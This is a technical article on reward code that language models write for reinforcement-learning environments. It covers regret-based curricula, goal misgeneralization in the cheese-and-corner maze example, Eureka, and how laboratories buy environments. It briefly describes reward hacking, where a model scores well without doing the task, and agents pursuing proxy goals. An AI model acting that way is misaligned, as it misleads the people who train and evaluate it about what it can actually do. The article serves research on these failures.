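# Model-written reward code as a free parameter of training environments

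## Training environments with parts left open, and who fills them in

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in a setting, usually a simulated one, and receives a score. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The setting and the scoring rule together make up the training environment. Its builders seldom fix every detail, leaving open things like where the walls of a maze stand or how slippery a floor is. They train the program across many versions so that it can cope with unfamiliar ones. Traditionally, a person wrote the scoring rule once and it applied to every version. Since about 2023, researchers have also had language models write scoring code, and in some current systems a model writes the world, the task and the score together. Different versions of an environment can then reward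 different things, so it is no longer obvious which goal the whole collection teaches, or where to find the goal its builders intended.

### Agents, rewards and levels

The program being trained is called the *agent*. At every step the environment is in some *state*, which is a complete description of the situation. The agent takes an *action*, and a *transition function* gives the next state, sometimes partly at random. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens. The *return* is the sum of these numbers over an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each available action in each situation. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, so if the reward function omits something people want, the policy will provide it only by chance.

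Agents rarely see the whole state. A mouse in a maze sees the corridor ahead and has to remember the rest. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has seven parts, $\langle A, O, S, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma \rangle$, which are the possible actions, observations and states, the transition function, a function from states to what the agent observes, the reward function and the discount factor. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to agents built on language models, for which an action is text or a tool call, an observation may be a web page or the output of a program, and the reward is often a check on whether the answer is correct.

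To describe an environment with parts left open, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, added one item to the list. Their *underspecified* POMDP, or UPOMDP, has a set $\Theta$ of free parameters, and the transition function takes a parameter as an extra input:

$$\mathcal{T}: S \times A \times \Theta \to \Delta(S),$$

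where $\Delta(S)$ stands for the probability distributions over states. Choose a value $\theta$ from $\Theta$ and an ordinary POMDP results, which the later literature calls a *level*. (Dennis and colleagues let the parameters change from step to step, as with a simulated robot that random forces push about; most later work fixes one $\theta$ per level.)

The reward function has no such extra input. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, even the position of the goal square is a free parameter, but every maze uses the same rule, which rewards the agent for reaching that square.

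### Random levels and high-regret levels

A person or an algorithm still has to choose the values of $\theta$. The simplest way is to draw them at random, typically with equal probability, which is called *domain randomization*. This takes little compute and often works, but interesting levels can be rare among random ones. Blocks scattered over a grid almost never form a maze, so an agent trained on scattered blocks gets little practice with mazes. An adversary could instead pick the levels where the agent scores worst, but this tends to make the levels too hard, because the surest way to get a low score is to pick a level nobody can solve, such as one with the goal walled in.

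*Regret* avoids both problems by comparing the agent with what was possible. In the notation of Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under reward function $R$. The regret of $\pi$ in that level is

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta),$$

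the shortfall from the best return any policy could get there. Some invented numbers show the difference. In an impossible maze the best return is 0 and the agent also gets 0, so its regret is 0. In a hard but solvable maze the best return is 0.8 and the agent gets 0.1, for a regret of 0.7. An adversary that minimises the agent's return picks the impossible maze, whereas one that maximises regret picks the solvable one.

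Computing regret exactly would require the optimal policy for every level, which would make training unnecessary. Dennis and colleagues therefore train a second agent alongside the first and use the difference between their returns as an estimate. A third network designs levels to widen this gap. Once the first agent has mastered the easy levels, only harder ones produce a gap, so a curriculum emerges without anyone designing it. Later methods store levels and replay those with high estimated regret, for example by using the best return seen so far in a level to approximate the best possible return.

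Estimates of regret are loose. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, cite evidence that two common estimates correlate poorly with how much an agent can learn from a level. They instead rank levels by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This score peaks when the agent succeeds half the time. So a system from the regret tradition need not maximise regret. When it does, it measures every term of the regret formula in units of $R$, so a level can have high regret only relative to some reward function.

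### The mouse and the cheese

A second weakness of random sampling is that the agent can learn the wrong goal. In the running example of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which lies in the top-left corner of nearly all the training mazes. A policy that heads for the corner therefore earns almost the same return as one that heads for the cheese. When the cheese is moved, the corner-seeking mouse still navigates the maze without a wrong turn, but it goes to the empty corner instead of the cheese.

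This is *goal misgeneralization*, a term that Langosco et al. and Shah et al. introduced in 2022 with demonstrations in trained agents. The agent stays capable in the new situation but uses that capability to pursue a *proxy goal*, which leads to much the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training levels. An agent that wandered aimlessly in an unfamiliar maze would be less worrying, since people would notice that it had failed to learn.

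Random sampling does little to stop a mouse from learning to run to the corner instead of to the cheese. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese lies away from the corner in one training maze out of a thousand. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 in average return, which is so little that ordinary training may never correct it. In the one unusual maze, though, its regret may be close to 1. A method that selects for high regret would train on such mazes repeatedly, which is the idea behind the theorems that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in favour of regret.

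Their definition of the odd maze is worth having exactly. Let $R$ be the true goal and $\tilde{R}$ the proxy goal, both of them reward functions. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{R}$ in that level is also optimal for $R$. For a constant $C \geq 0$, a level $\theta$ is *C-distinguishing* if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \not\subseteq \{\pi : V^{R}(\pi;\theta) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C\}.$$

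A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal under the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best true return. For example, if the cheese lies on one of two equally short routes to the corner, a corner-seeking mouse may pick it up on the way or miss it by taking the other route. The level still counts as distinguishing, which is why the paper's full term is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". When $C = 0$, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. A larger $C$ leaves some levels in between, where following the proxy can lose some true return, but no more than $C$.

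The definition assumes a single reward function $R$. In this formalism, $\theta$ determines where an episode starts and how actions change the state, while $R$ is separate from $\theta$ and applies to every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also state the assumption that training supplies a reliable reward for the true goal in distinguishing levels, and they acknowledge that real reward functions may fail in these edge cases. If a language model writes new reward code for each maze, and some programs reward reaching the cheese while others reward reaching the corner, there is no single $R$ to use in the definition. Someone has to specify which reward function the levels are distinguishing *with respect to*, and the training setup no longer contains an obvious candidate.

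### Which parts the language model writes

Dennis and colleagues' line of work on environment design mostly kept to a single task. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) criticize this in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* and vary tasks along with levels, though they draw both from hand-written samplers. Other projects used language models to write code for parts of the environment, and which parts the models wrote differed between projects.

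*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write only the reward code, since people had already supplied the simulated robots and a fitness function for each task. *CodeMidas* (Luo, 2026) describes a related pipeline that uses 3,185 existing codebases as its worlds. Coding agents explore what the software does, write a specification for part of it, and write tests that serve as the reward, using the original code's behaviour as a reference. The pipeline produced 5,545 training tasks.

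*Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reverses the arrangement. The model writes obstacle courses for a four-legged robot, as programs that set the height of the ground and the coordinates of eight waypoints. Every method in the comparison uses the same reward. On 20 test courses, the resulting policy reached nearly two more waypoints on average than one trained on courses that people had designed.

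*Dreaming in Code* falls between these. For the survival game Craftax, the model writes starting conditions, rules such as how much damage a blow does, and a goal that combines game achievements. It does not write the reward formula, which is the game's own reward plus a bonus for meeting the goal. Mitsides and colleagues found that without the bonus, agents kept collecting the game's easy early rewards and ignored the level's goal. They make the bonus at least twice the agent's recent return in the full game so that the goal outweighs the game's own reward. Their version of the UPOMDP also makes the level an input to the reward function, a small change in notation that removes the single fixed objective.

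In three other systems, the model writes both the world and the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an agent that fills a database, writes tools for querying it, and then writes tasks, each with a Python function that verifies the answer. One example task is planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou under complicated budget rules. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates 1,000 app-like environments from a seed list of 100 names. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has the model write a separate success check in addition to the world and reward.

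| System | Described by | World and rules | Reward in training | Judge of success on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Ma and colleagues | People | Model | People: a fitness function for each task |
| CodeMidas | Luo | Existing codebases | Model: tests | The same tests |
| Eurekaverse | Liang and colleagues | Model | People | People: waypoints reached on test courses |
| Dreaming in Code | Mitsides and colleagues | Model, within the game engine | People's formula, with a goal the model writes | The goal the model writes |
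| DeepSeek-V3.2, general-agent tasks | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Model | Model: verification function | The same function |
| Agent World Model | Wang and colleagues | Model | Model: checking code plus a model's verdict | The same verdict |
| OMNI-EPIC | Faldor and colleagues | Model | Model | Model: a separate function |

In Eureka, bad reward code gets a low score on a metric that people supplied. The closest equivalent in the DeepSeek pipeline is a sample solution, which the same agent writes along with the verification function. If the solution fails verification, the agent revises one or the other until they agree. But if the agent misreads the task, both programs can contain the same error and still agree.

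*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports 4,417 fully synthetic tasks out of some 85,000 agent tasks, about one in twenty. The rest ran on real search engines, real code repositories and the like, so it would be wrong to infer that laboratories now train mainly on worlds of this kind. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) arranges the possibilities as a ladder. On the bottom rung, people judge each attempt. On the top rung, which the paper describes as an idealisation, the policies, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together with little continuing human input.

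### How laboratories obtain environments in 2026

Laboratories buy much of their supply of training environments. Early in 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published what Barber and Denain had learned from 18 people at environment start-ups, newer AI companies and frontier laboratories. In this trade, a "task" is a prompt together with a grader, so the buyer also gets the reward code. The sellers include specialised start-ups and data vendors such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Laboratories also build their own environments, increasingly so according to one founder, and some work with the companies whose software they want their models to operate.

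Interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. A website replica costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of something like Slack may cost $300,000. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that American vendors are selling Chinese laboratories roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including environments. For tasks as vague as making a good slide deck, vendors often hire consultants or designers to write the grading rubric.

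So people still write a good deal of what frontier models train on, though even the buyers find it hard to say how much. One researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed asked how anyone could be sure that paid contractors were "not just using LLMs". Another complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that builders let a model write the replica and barely check it. In *reward hacking*, a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Interviewees named resistance to it more consistently than any other quality, but the first version of a grader seldom has it.

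Model-written environments are attractive because they are cheap. Wang and colleagues report about $57 in model fees per hundred samples for their whole pipeline, or less than a dollar each, compared with $300,000 for a copy of Slack, though their environments are surely cruder.

NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* shows how little a person now needs to write. The user gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.5, a prompt of a few lines. It asked for an environment named "star count" that teaches a model to count stars of different colours on canvases of different resolutions. It also gave an existing environment as a reference and asked to see several examples. Codex wrote the environment, including the code that generates the pictures and the evaluator. A second prompt told Codex to train a small vision model, Qwen3-VL-2B, within five hours on a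 machine with a single GPU. Training raised the number of exactly correct answers on 64 held-out pictures from 16 (25.0%) to 62 (96.9%).

That gain came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct answers, not from reinforcement learning. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, had failed to improve accuracy in an earlier session. The environment supplied examples and was used to test the model. Its scoring code gave partial credit for near misses, although the prompt NVIDIA printed includes nothing about partial credit. As a result, the small model's mean reward was already 0.705 before any training, when it got three pictures in four wrong.

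## A formal model: a distribution over worlds and objectives

When a model writes both the world and the scoring, as Codex did for NVIDIA's star-counting task, the free parameter needs two parts:

$$\theta = (d, r).$$

The dynamics $d$ are the layout of a training world and the way actions change it. The reward code $r$ is the program that turns what happens in that world into a number. Together, $d$ and $r$ define one level.

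Either the world or the reward code can change while the other stays the same. Faldor and colleagues describe a simulated robot with a ball and a moving target. The code rewards a hit if the task is to hit the target and penalises contact if the task is to steer the ball around it, and the simulated world can be the same for both tasks. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning environments, uses "environment" for the states, actions and transitions and "task" for the reward defined on them, so one environment can support any number of tasks.

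In real code, the boundary between $d$ and the reward is less clear. The model in OMNI-EPIC writes four functions for each environment: one places the objects, one moves the world forward a step, one returns the reward and one ends the episode. The ending rule belongs with $d$, but it can also affect how much reward the robot collects. In a task about crossing a bridge with moving segments, the reward function rewards progress and the episode ends if the robot falls off. A robot that falls therefore loses the reward for any further progress, even if the reward code contains nothing about falling.

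### The generator as a joint distribution

Let $x$ be the request. One request can lead to many different pairs, so the generator amounts to a probability distribution $\Lambda(d, r \mid x)$ over worlds and reward codes together. Any such distribution splits into two factors:

$$\Lambda(d, r \mid x) = \Lambda(d \mid x)\,\Lambda(r \mid d, x).$$

The first factor gives the probability of each world, and the second gives the probability of each reward code given that world. In the older setup, with one hand-written reward, the second factor assigns probability 1 to the same $r$ in every world. Eurekaverse still works this way, since the model writes only the terrain. Eureka instead varies the reward code in a world that people fixed.

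Ordinary training on random draws from $\Lambda$ pushes the policy towards a high value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(d,r) \sim \Lambda}\left[V^{r}(\pi; d)\right],$$

which is the average return when each level's own code does the scoring.

The second factor depends on $d$ because a generator rarely writes the world and the reward separately. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the model above. It treats environments as "factorizable distributions over transitions, observations, and rewards", and its system produces a new environment for about four dollars. The system expands a theme into a description of goals, rules and reward conditions, which coding agents then turn into programs. A misunderstanding in the description can therefore end up in both the world and the reward. The finished code has separate layers for what the agent observes and how those observations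 are presented, but the transitions and the reward share a layer.

*ClawEnvKit* (2026) generates environments for agents that read email and call software services. Each environment includes the task text as well as the world, which is the contents of a few mock databases, and the score, which is a weighted sum of checks. A language model supplies all three.

Filters change the distribution too. Zhang and colleagues began with 100 themes and kept 65 environments after discarding those whose code did not run, those that did not produce valid levels, and those in which a weaker language model consistently outscored a stronger one. The last test removes reward code that is close to random. It is much less effective against code that consistently rewards the wrong thing, because a stronger model will usually be better at the wrong thing too. Below, $\Lambda$ means the distribution that the agent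 trains on after any filtering.

### Published definitions of the reward

Papers on environment design differ over whether the reward may depend on $\theta$. In the original definition by Dennis and colleagues, $\theta$ enters only the transition function. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) also keeps one reward function for all levels. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) adds $\theta$ to the inputs of the reward function, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own reward function. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) introduces a reward that depends on $\theta$ with the words "Following Dennis et al.", although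 the reward in Dennis and colleagues' definition does not depend on $\theta$.

| Work | Form of the reward function | Does it take θ as an input? |
|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues | $S \to \mathbb{R}$ | No |
| Mediratta and colleagues | $S \times \Theta \to \mathbb{R}$ | Yes |
| Beukman and colleagues | $S \times A \to \mathbb{R}$ | No |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | $S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}$ | No: they define the reward apart from the environment |
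| Mead and colleagues | $\mathcal{R}^{\theta}$, one for each level | Yes |
| Liu and Chen | $S \times A \times S \times \Theta \to \mathbb{R}$ | Yes |

The papers by Mediratta, Beukman and Abdel Sadek handle the reward in three different ways, but this doesn't look like a dispute, since Michael Dennis, the first author of the original definition, co-wrote all of them. The environments in this literature are mostly mazes, racing tracks and walking courses. Success in a maze means reaching the goal wherever it is, so a reward that "depends on $\theta$" may depend only on where the goal square is.

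The formalism allowed the reward function $r$ to vary long before language models began to write it. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) lets a hidden "context", such as the age of a website's visitor, determine both the transitions and the rewards. It then assumes that the rewards are the same in every context, to simplify the writing. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) still lists variation in the reward function among the underexplored settings.

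### Moving the code into the state

The choice between these definitions makes no mathematical difference. Suppose that $r$ varies from level to level. Attach the level's reward program to every state, so that a state is now a pair $(s, r)$. The world moves as before, and the attached program stays the same throughout an episode. Then define a single reward function for all levels:

$$\bar{R}(s, r) = r(s).$$

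This function takes a situation and a program and runs the program on the situation. It is the same function in every level, just as a Python interpreter is the same whichever script it runs. If rewards also depend on the action or the next state, $\bar{R}$ takes those as inputs too, and the argument is otherwise unchanged.

Now leave the agent's observations alone. It sees whatever it used to see of $s$, and it sees $r$ only if it could see $r$ before. Every policy then produces the same actions, states and rewards as it did before, with the same probabilities. So for every policy and every level,

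$$V^{\bar{R}}(\pi; \theta) = V^{r}(\pi; d).$$

Since all the returns agree, the best policies and each policy's regret agree too. Kirk and colleagues use this construction as their definition. Their state space is the product of an underlying state space and a set of contexts, and the context stays fixed within an episode. The theorems of Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume finite sets of states and levels. This condition also holds, because only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length.

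An example in Beukman and colleagues already works this way. In their T-shaped mazes, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing, while in their ordinary mazes it is 0.9 and 0. Their definition has one reward function that does not take the level as an input, which is consistent with these different rewards as long as the state includes the kind of maze.

Hallak and colleagues object to folding the context into the state. With two contexts, the enlarged model contains two copies of the same world with no transitions between them, and a learner that treats the copies as unrelated has to learn everything twice. This is a good reason to design the learner carefully, but it doesn't affect the equation above. A neural network that receives the same input in both copies will treat them alike anyway.

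Varying reward code creates a practical problem of scale. The objective $J$ averages scores from different programs, which need not use the same units. If one level gives a reward of 100 for success and ninety-nine others give 1, the first level accounts for slightly more than half of the total reward available to the agent. Zhang and colleagues put scores on a common scale by having their coding agents write a function that gives each environment's maximum reward. This function is also generated code, so it can be wrong.

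### What "the true reward" refers to

High return is well defined under either notation. But definitions that compare a proxy goal with a true goal $R$, such as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition of a distinguishing level, are ambiguous when $\theta = (d, r)$, because there are two candidates for $R$.

One option is to define the true goal by each level's own code, so that the goal is whatever that level's program rewards. On the enlarged state, $\bar{R}$ is a fixed function, so it can replace $R$ in the definition. All the theorems still hold, but they now apply to that goal. The generator also cannot write a wrong reward, because whatever it writes is correct by definition.

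The other candidate is a single goal $R^*$ behind all the levels. Each program $r$ is then an attempt to express $R^*$, and some attempts fail. This is closer to how people talk about bugs in reward code, but neither the UPOMDP nor $\Lambda$ includes $R^*$.

The formalism does not distinguish between a different task and a faulty reward. In Faldor and colleagues' example, one program rewards hitting the target and another penalises touching it. Neither would be considered a mistake, because the system is supposed to produce many tasks and these are two of them. But if the request is to train a mouse to find cheese, and one program rewards reaching the cheese while another rewards reaching the top-left corner, the second looks like a bug. Both cases have the same structure, with one world and two reward codes that disagree. They differ in what someone asked for, which $\bar{R}$ does not include.

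Abdel Sadek and colleagues could avoid the question because their training signal comes only from the true goal. They note that they never use the corner goal as the reward function, but a generator may do so in some of its levels.

### Three sources of ambiguity

It helps to separate three reasons why training might not settle which goal the agent ends up with.

In some levels, an agent pursuing either of two goals earns the same reward. For example, when the cheese is in the corner of a maze, seeking the cheese and seeking the corner score the same. This happens even when one perfect reward function scores every level. The remedy is to add levels with the cheese somewhere else.

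Two mazes can have identical walls and cheese but different reward code, with one program giving reward at the cheese and the other at the corner. Moving the cheese doesn't resolve this, because each new maze comes with a new program that could reward either location. Someone has to check the programs or decide which of them count.

The agent may also be unable to see which code is scoring it. When two programs disagree, an agent that can't tell which is in use has to act the same way under both, and will be wrong under one. Much of the earlier literature assumes that the agent can see what determines its reward. Kirk and colleagues, for example, assume that a self-driving car can observe the destination that determines its reward. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes that the agent observes both the whole context and how the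 reward would change if the context changed slightly. The second assumption makes sense for something like a friction coefficient, but there is usually no small step from one reward program to another.

With a single fixed reward, only the problem of uninformative levels remains, because there is no other reward code that could disagree with it or be in force instead. The agent can still lack information about the world. Beukman and colleagues' T-shaped mazes, for example, look identical to the agent but call for different behaviour, so no policy can be best in both. The agent doesn't know which way to go, but success means reaching the goal in either maze. The enlarged state blurs the distinction between not knowing how to reach the goal and not knowing what counts as success, because it treats the position of a goal and the text of a reward program alike, as parts of a state that the agent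 may not observe. The distinction still matters when deciding what the agent ought to do.

### Cheese, corner and two reward programs

The following example, original to this reference, adapts the cheese mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues by letting the reward code vary. The cheese is away from the top-left corner in a share $\alpha$ of the levels and in that corner in the rest. Levels with the cheese away from the corner are *separating*, because a cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse go to different places in them. The code rewards reaching the corner in a share $q$ of the separating levels and reaching the cheese in the other separating levels. The reward is 1, with no discounting.

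We change one rule from the original, where an episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 128 steps. Under that rule, a mouse could visit the corner and then go on to the cheese. Here the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either place, so it can't collect the reward by visiting both. We also assume that it can reach each place without passing through the other.

Two layouts and two programs make four kinds of level. The variable $q'$ is the share of non-separating levels in which the code rewards reaching the corner.

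| Where the cheese is | What the code pays for | Share of levels | Return of cheese policy | Return of corner policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | Cheese | $(1-\alpha)(1-q')$ | 1 | 1 |
| In the corner | Corner | $(1-\alpha)q'$ | 1 | 1 |
| Elsewhere | Cheese | $\alpha(1-q)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | Corner | $\alpha q$ | 0 | 1 |

The cheese policy fails only where the cheese is elsewhere and the code pays for the corner, so its average return is $1 - \alpha q$. The corner policy fails only where the cheese is elsewhere and the code pays for the cheese, so it averages $1 - \alpha(1-q)$. Subtracting gives the advantage of the cheese policy:

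$$(1 - \alpha q) - \big(1 - \alpha(1-q)\big) = \alpha(1 - 2q).$$

Suppose that one level in a hundred is separating, so $\alpha = 0.01$.

| $q$ | Cheese policy | Corner policy | Advantage of cheese policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.994 | 0.996 | −0.002 |

When all the code is correct, the cheese policy has an advantage of only 0.01 in average return, because separating levels are rare. Miswritten code reduces this advantage, since each separating level with miswritten code takes a reward from the cheese policy and gives one to the corner policy. At $q = 0.1$, ten separating levels in a thousand give the cheese policy the same advantage as eight with correct code. At $q = 0.5$, the two policies have the same average return. Above 0.5, training favours the corner policy, and a better learning algorithm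 would learn it more reliably.

A mouse that cannot see the code gains nothing by randomising between the cheese and the corner. Suppose the layout gives no hint about the code, and the mouse goes to the cheese with probability $m$ in separating levels. Its average return there is $m(1-q) + (1-m)q$. This is linear in $m$, so either always going to the cheese or always going to the corner is best, except at $q = 0.5$, where every choice of $m$ is equally good. Even the best choice loses $\alpha \min(q, 1-q)$ overall, which is 0.001 at $q = 0.1$ and 0.005 at $q = 0.5$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the term *irreducible regret* for the loss that arises whenever a policy has to act without knowing which of several levels it is in and those levels require different behaviour.

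### A mouse that can read the code

A mouse that reads the program before it moves goes to the cheese when the code rewards the cheese and to the corner when the code rewards the corner, so its return is 1 in all four kinds of level. It does better than both other policies whenever $q$ is strictly between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy can see the level, combining the best policy for each level gives a single policy that is optimal in every level.

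In their main theorems, the policy takes $\theta$ as an input, so if $r$ becomes part of $\theta$, the theorems assume that the agent can read the reward code. This assumption matters in their experiments, where the mouse receives a grid with three channels marking the walls, the mouse and the cheese. The grid is enough if reaching the cheese always earns reward. If the reward code varies, the mouse also needs to know which code applies, and the grid doesn't show that. The mouse couldn't infer it from earlier rewards in the episode either, because the only reward comes at the end.

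Whether the code-reading mouse has learned the right goal depends on what "the true reward" refers to. If it refers to each level's own code, this mouse is the only one of the three that always pursues it. If the true goal is the cheese, the code-reading mouse goes to the wrong place in every separating level whose code rewards the corner, so it reaches the cheese in a share $1 - \alpha q$ of levels, while the cheese policy reaches it in all of them. The code-reading mouse still scores higher in training than the cheese policy.

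### Why an overall error rate can mislead

The formula $\alpha(1-2q)$ does not contain $q'$. When the cheese is in the corner, the mouse earns the same reward whichever place the code names, so mistakes there have no effect on the comparison. But someone who checks the reward code is likely to count all mistakes together. Reading every program would give an overall error rate of

$$e = \alpha q + (1-\alpha) q'.$$

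With $\alpha$ still at 0.01, the overall error rate can be misleading, as two invented generators show. The first makes no mistakes on the non-separating levels, where the cheese is in the corner, but gets 60% of the separating levels wrong. Its overall error rate is only 0.6%, yet training on its levels favours the corner policy. The second gets half of the non-separating levels wrong and none of the separating ones, so the cheese policy keeps its full advantage of 0.01 despite an overall error rate of 49.5%.

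If mistakes were independent of the layout, $q$ would equal $e$ and the overall rate would be enough. But independence is an assumption about the second factor, $\Lambda(r \mid d, x)$, and there is little reason to make it when a generator writes the world and the reward from one description. Checking a random sample of programs is also an inefficient way to test this assumption, because only about ten of 1,000 programs would come from separating levels.

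The method of checking also matters. Suppose the checker runs each program in its own level instead of reading it. A program that rewards reaching the corner works perfectly when the cheese is there, so the test finds mistakes only in separating levels. With $q = 0.6$, the test passes 99.4% of the levels, however many of the other programs reward reaching the wrong place.

An automatic filter can make the problem worse. Suppose that $q = 0.1$ and that the generator also writes a sample solution and keeps only the levels that the solution solves. If the solution heads for the corner, the filter discards every separating level whose code correctly rewards reaching the cheese. Only separating levels with miswritten code remain, so $q$ rises to 1. These make up about one in a thousand of the remaining levels, and the corner policy now earns full reward on every level that remains.

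## The view that the goal is a separate test of success

If two reward programs for the same maze disagree, nothing in the training distribution determines which one is faulty. But the people who set up the training can usually check afterwards whether it worked, by watching the robot run or counting how often it reaches the finish. On one view, this later test is the intended goal, and the reward code helps with training but doesn't define the goal.

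### Reward code as a training aid

Faldor and colleagues illustrate the difference with the task "run forward". A success check can be a single line of code that tests whether the robot has passed a certain point. That line is a poor training signal, because a robot that keeps falling over never reaches the point and so never learns which of its movements helped. The reward function therefore gives reward for forward speed and for cyclic joint movements that look like natural running, a technique called *reward shaping*. The cyclic joint movements are not themselves part of the goal, so anyone who infers the goal from the reward code will get it wrong, even if the code has no bugs.

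People who write reward functions also seem to regard them as attempts to capture a separate goal. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said that their rewards were suboptimal. A reward function that defined the goal could not be suboptimal, so the 89% must have been comparing their rewards with some other standard.

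The *reward design problem*, which Ma and colleagues take from Singh, Lewis and Barto, gives that standard a symbol. The problem has four parts. The world model $M$ consists of the states, the actions and the transition function, so it corresponds to the dynamics $d$. The second part is the space $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions. The third is a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}_M$, which takes a reward function and returns a policy trained on it in $M$. The last is a *fitness function* $F$, which gives any policy a score. The task is to find

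$$r^* \in \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} F(\mathcal{A}_M(r)),$$

a reward function that produces the policy with the highest fitness. The designer can use $F$ only through queries, which means submitting a policy and getting a number back. In Eureka's version, every part is code, and the designer is a language model that also receives a description of the task in words.

The formula includes the learning algorithm but not the description. The description helps the language model propose good candidates, but if it disagrees with $F$, the best reward is still the one that does best by $F$. Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward can work very differently with another algorithm, or with the same algorithm under other settings. This is normal for a training aid, but it would be strange if changing the learning rate made a statement of the goal wrong.

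On this view, code that rewards mice for reaching the corner of a maze is faulty only because the mice it trains fail a test of whether they find the cheese. If strange-looking code trained mice that always found the cheese, nothing would be wrong with it.

### Choosing rewards by their results

Eureka searches for good rewards by trying many. GPT-4 receives the source code of a simulated robot's environment, without any existing reward code, and a short description of the task. It writes 16 reward programs, the system trains a policy on each one that runs, and $F$ scores the policies. GPT-4 then receives the best program and a summary of how each term in its reward changed during training, and writes 16 variations. Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per environment, for a total of 400 reward programs each.

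The Eureka paper tested this on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. Active researchers had already written a shaped reward for every task. According to the paper's abstract, Eureka's rewards did better than these expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, which is 24 of the 29. A few of those may be ties, because the detailed results use the phrase "exceeds or performs on par" for the same number of tasks.

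For nine of the tasks, Ma and colleagues used a scale on which a policy trained directly on $F$ scores 0 and a policy trained on the experts' reward scores 1, provided that the experts' shaping helped. This scale would make little sense if training on $F$ were the best way to do well on $F$. The test that people care about can differ from the reward that trains the best policy, even when both are available as code.

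Ma and colleagues measured how closely Eureka's rewards matched the experts' on the same nine tasks. Most correlations were weak, and they were weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative, meaning that Eureka's reward tended to be high where the expert's was low. Yet policies trained on those Eureka rewards scored much higher on $F$ than policies trained on the experts'.

This is good evidence for treating reward code as a training aid. If the experts' code had defined the goal, a program that correlated negatively with it would have defined something close to the opposite goal, and its policies should have done badly at the task. The experiment shows that people can discard the experts' reward code and still get policies that do well on a test they chose beforehand. It can't show that $F$ is the goal, because $F$ was also the measure of success.

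A test also covers only the levels in which someone runs it. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of a hundred, and the test consists of 100 mazes drawn at random. The probability that the cheese is in the corner in all 100 is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and in that case a mouse that always runs to the corner gets a perfect score. Someone who holds that the test is the goal could accept that this mouse has learned the goal. Most people would instead object that the test needed more mazes with the cheese elsewhere, but that objection relies on an idea of the goal that was not in the test.

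### Tests that people overrule

Ma and colleagues grant that $F$ may not fully match what people want, and that many open-ended tasks may have no $F$ at all. As an alternative, they had a person watch a simulated humanoid learning to run and describe what should change. GPT-4 revised the reward using only those comments. Twenty people from outside the project then watched two videos in random order, one of this runner and one of the runner trained on the best reward Eureka found using $F$. A large majority preferred the runner trained with comments, which was slightly slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

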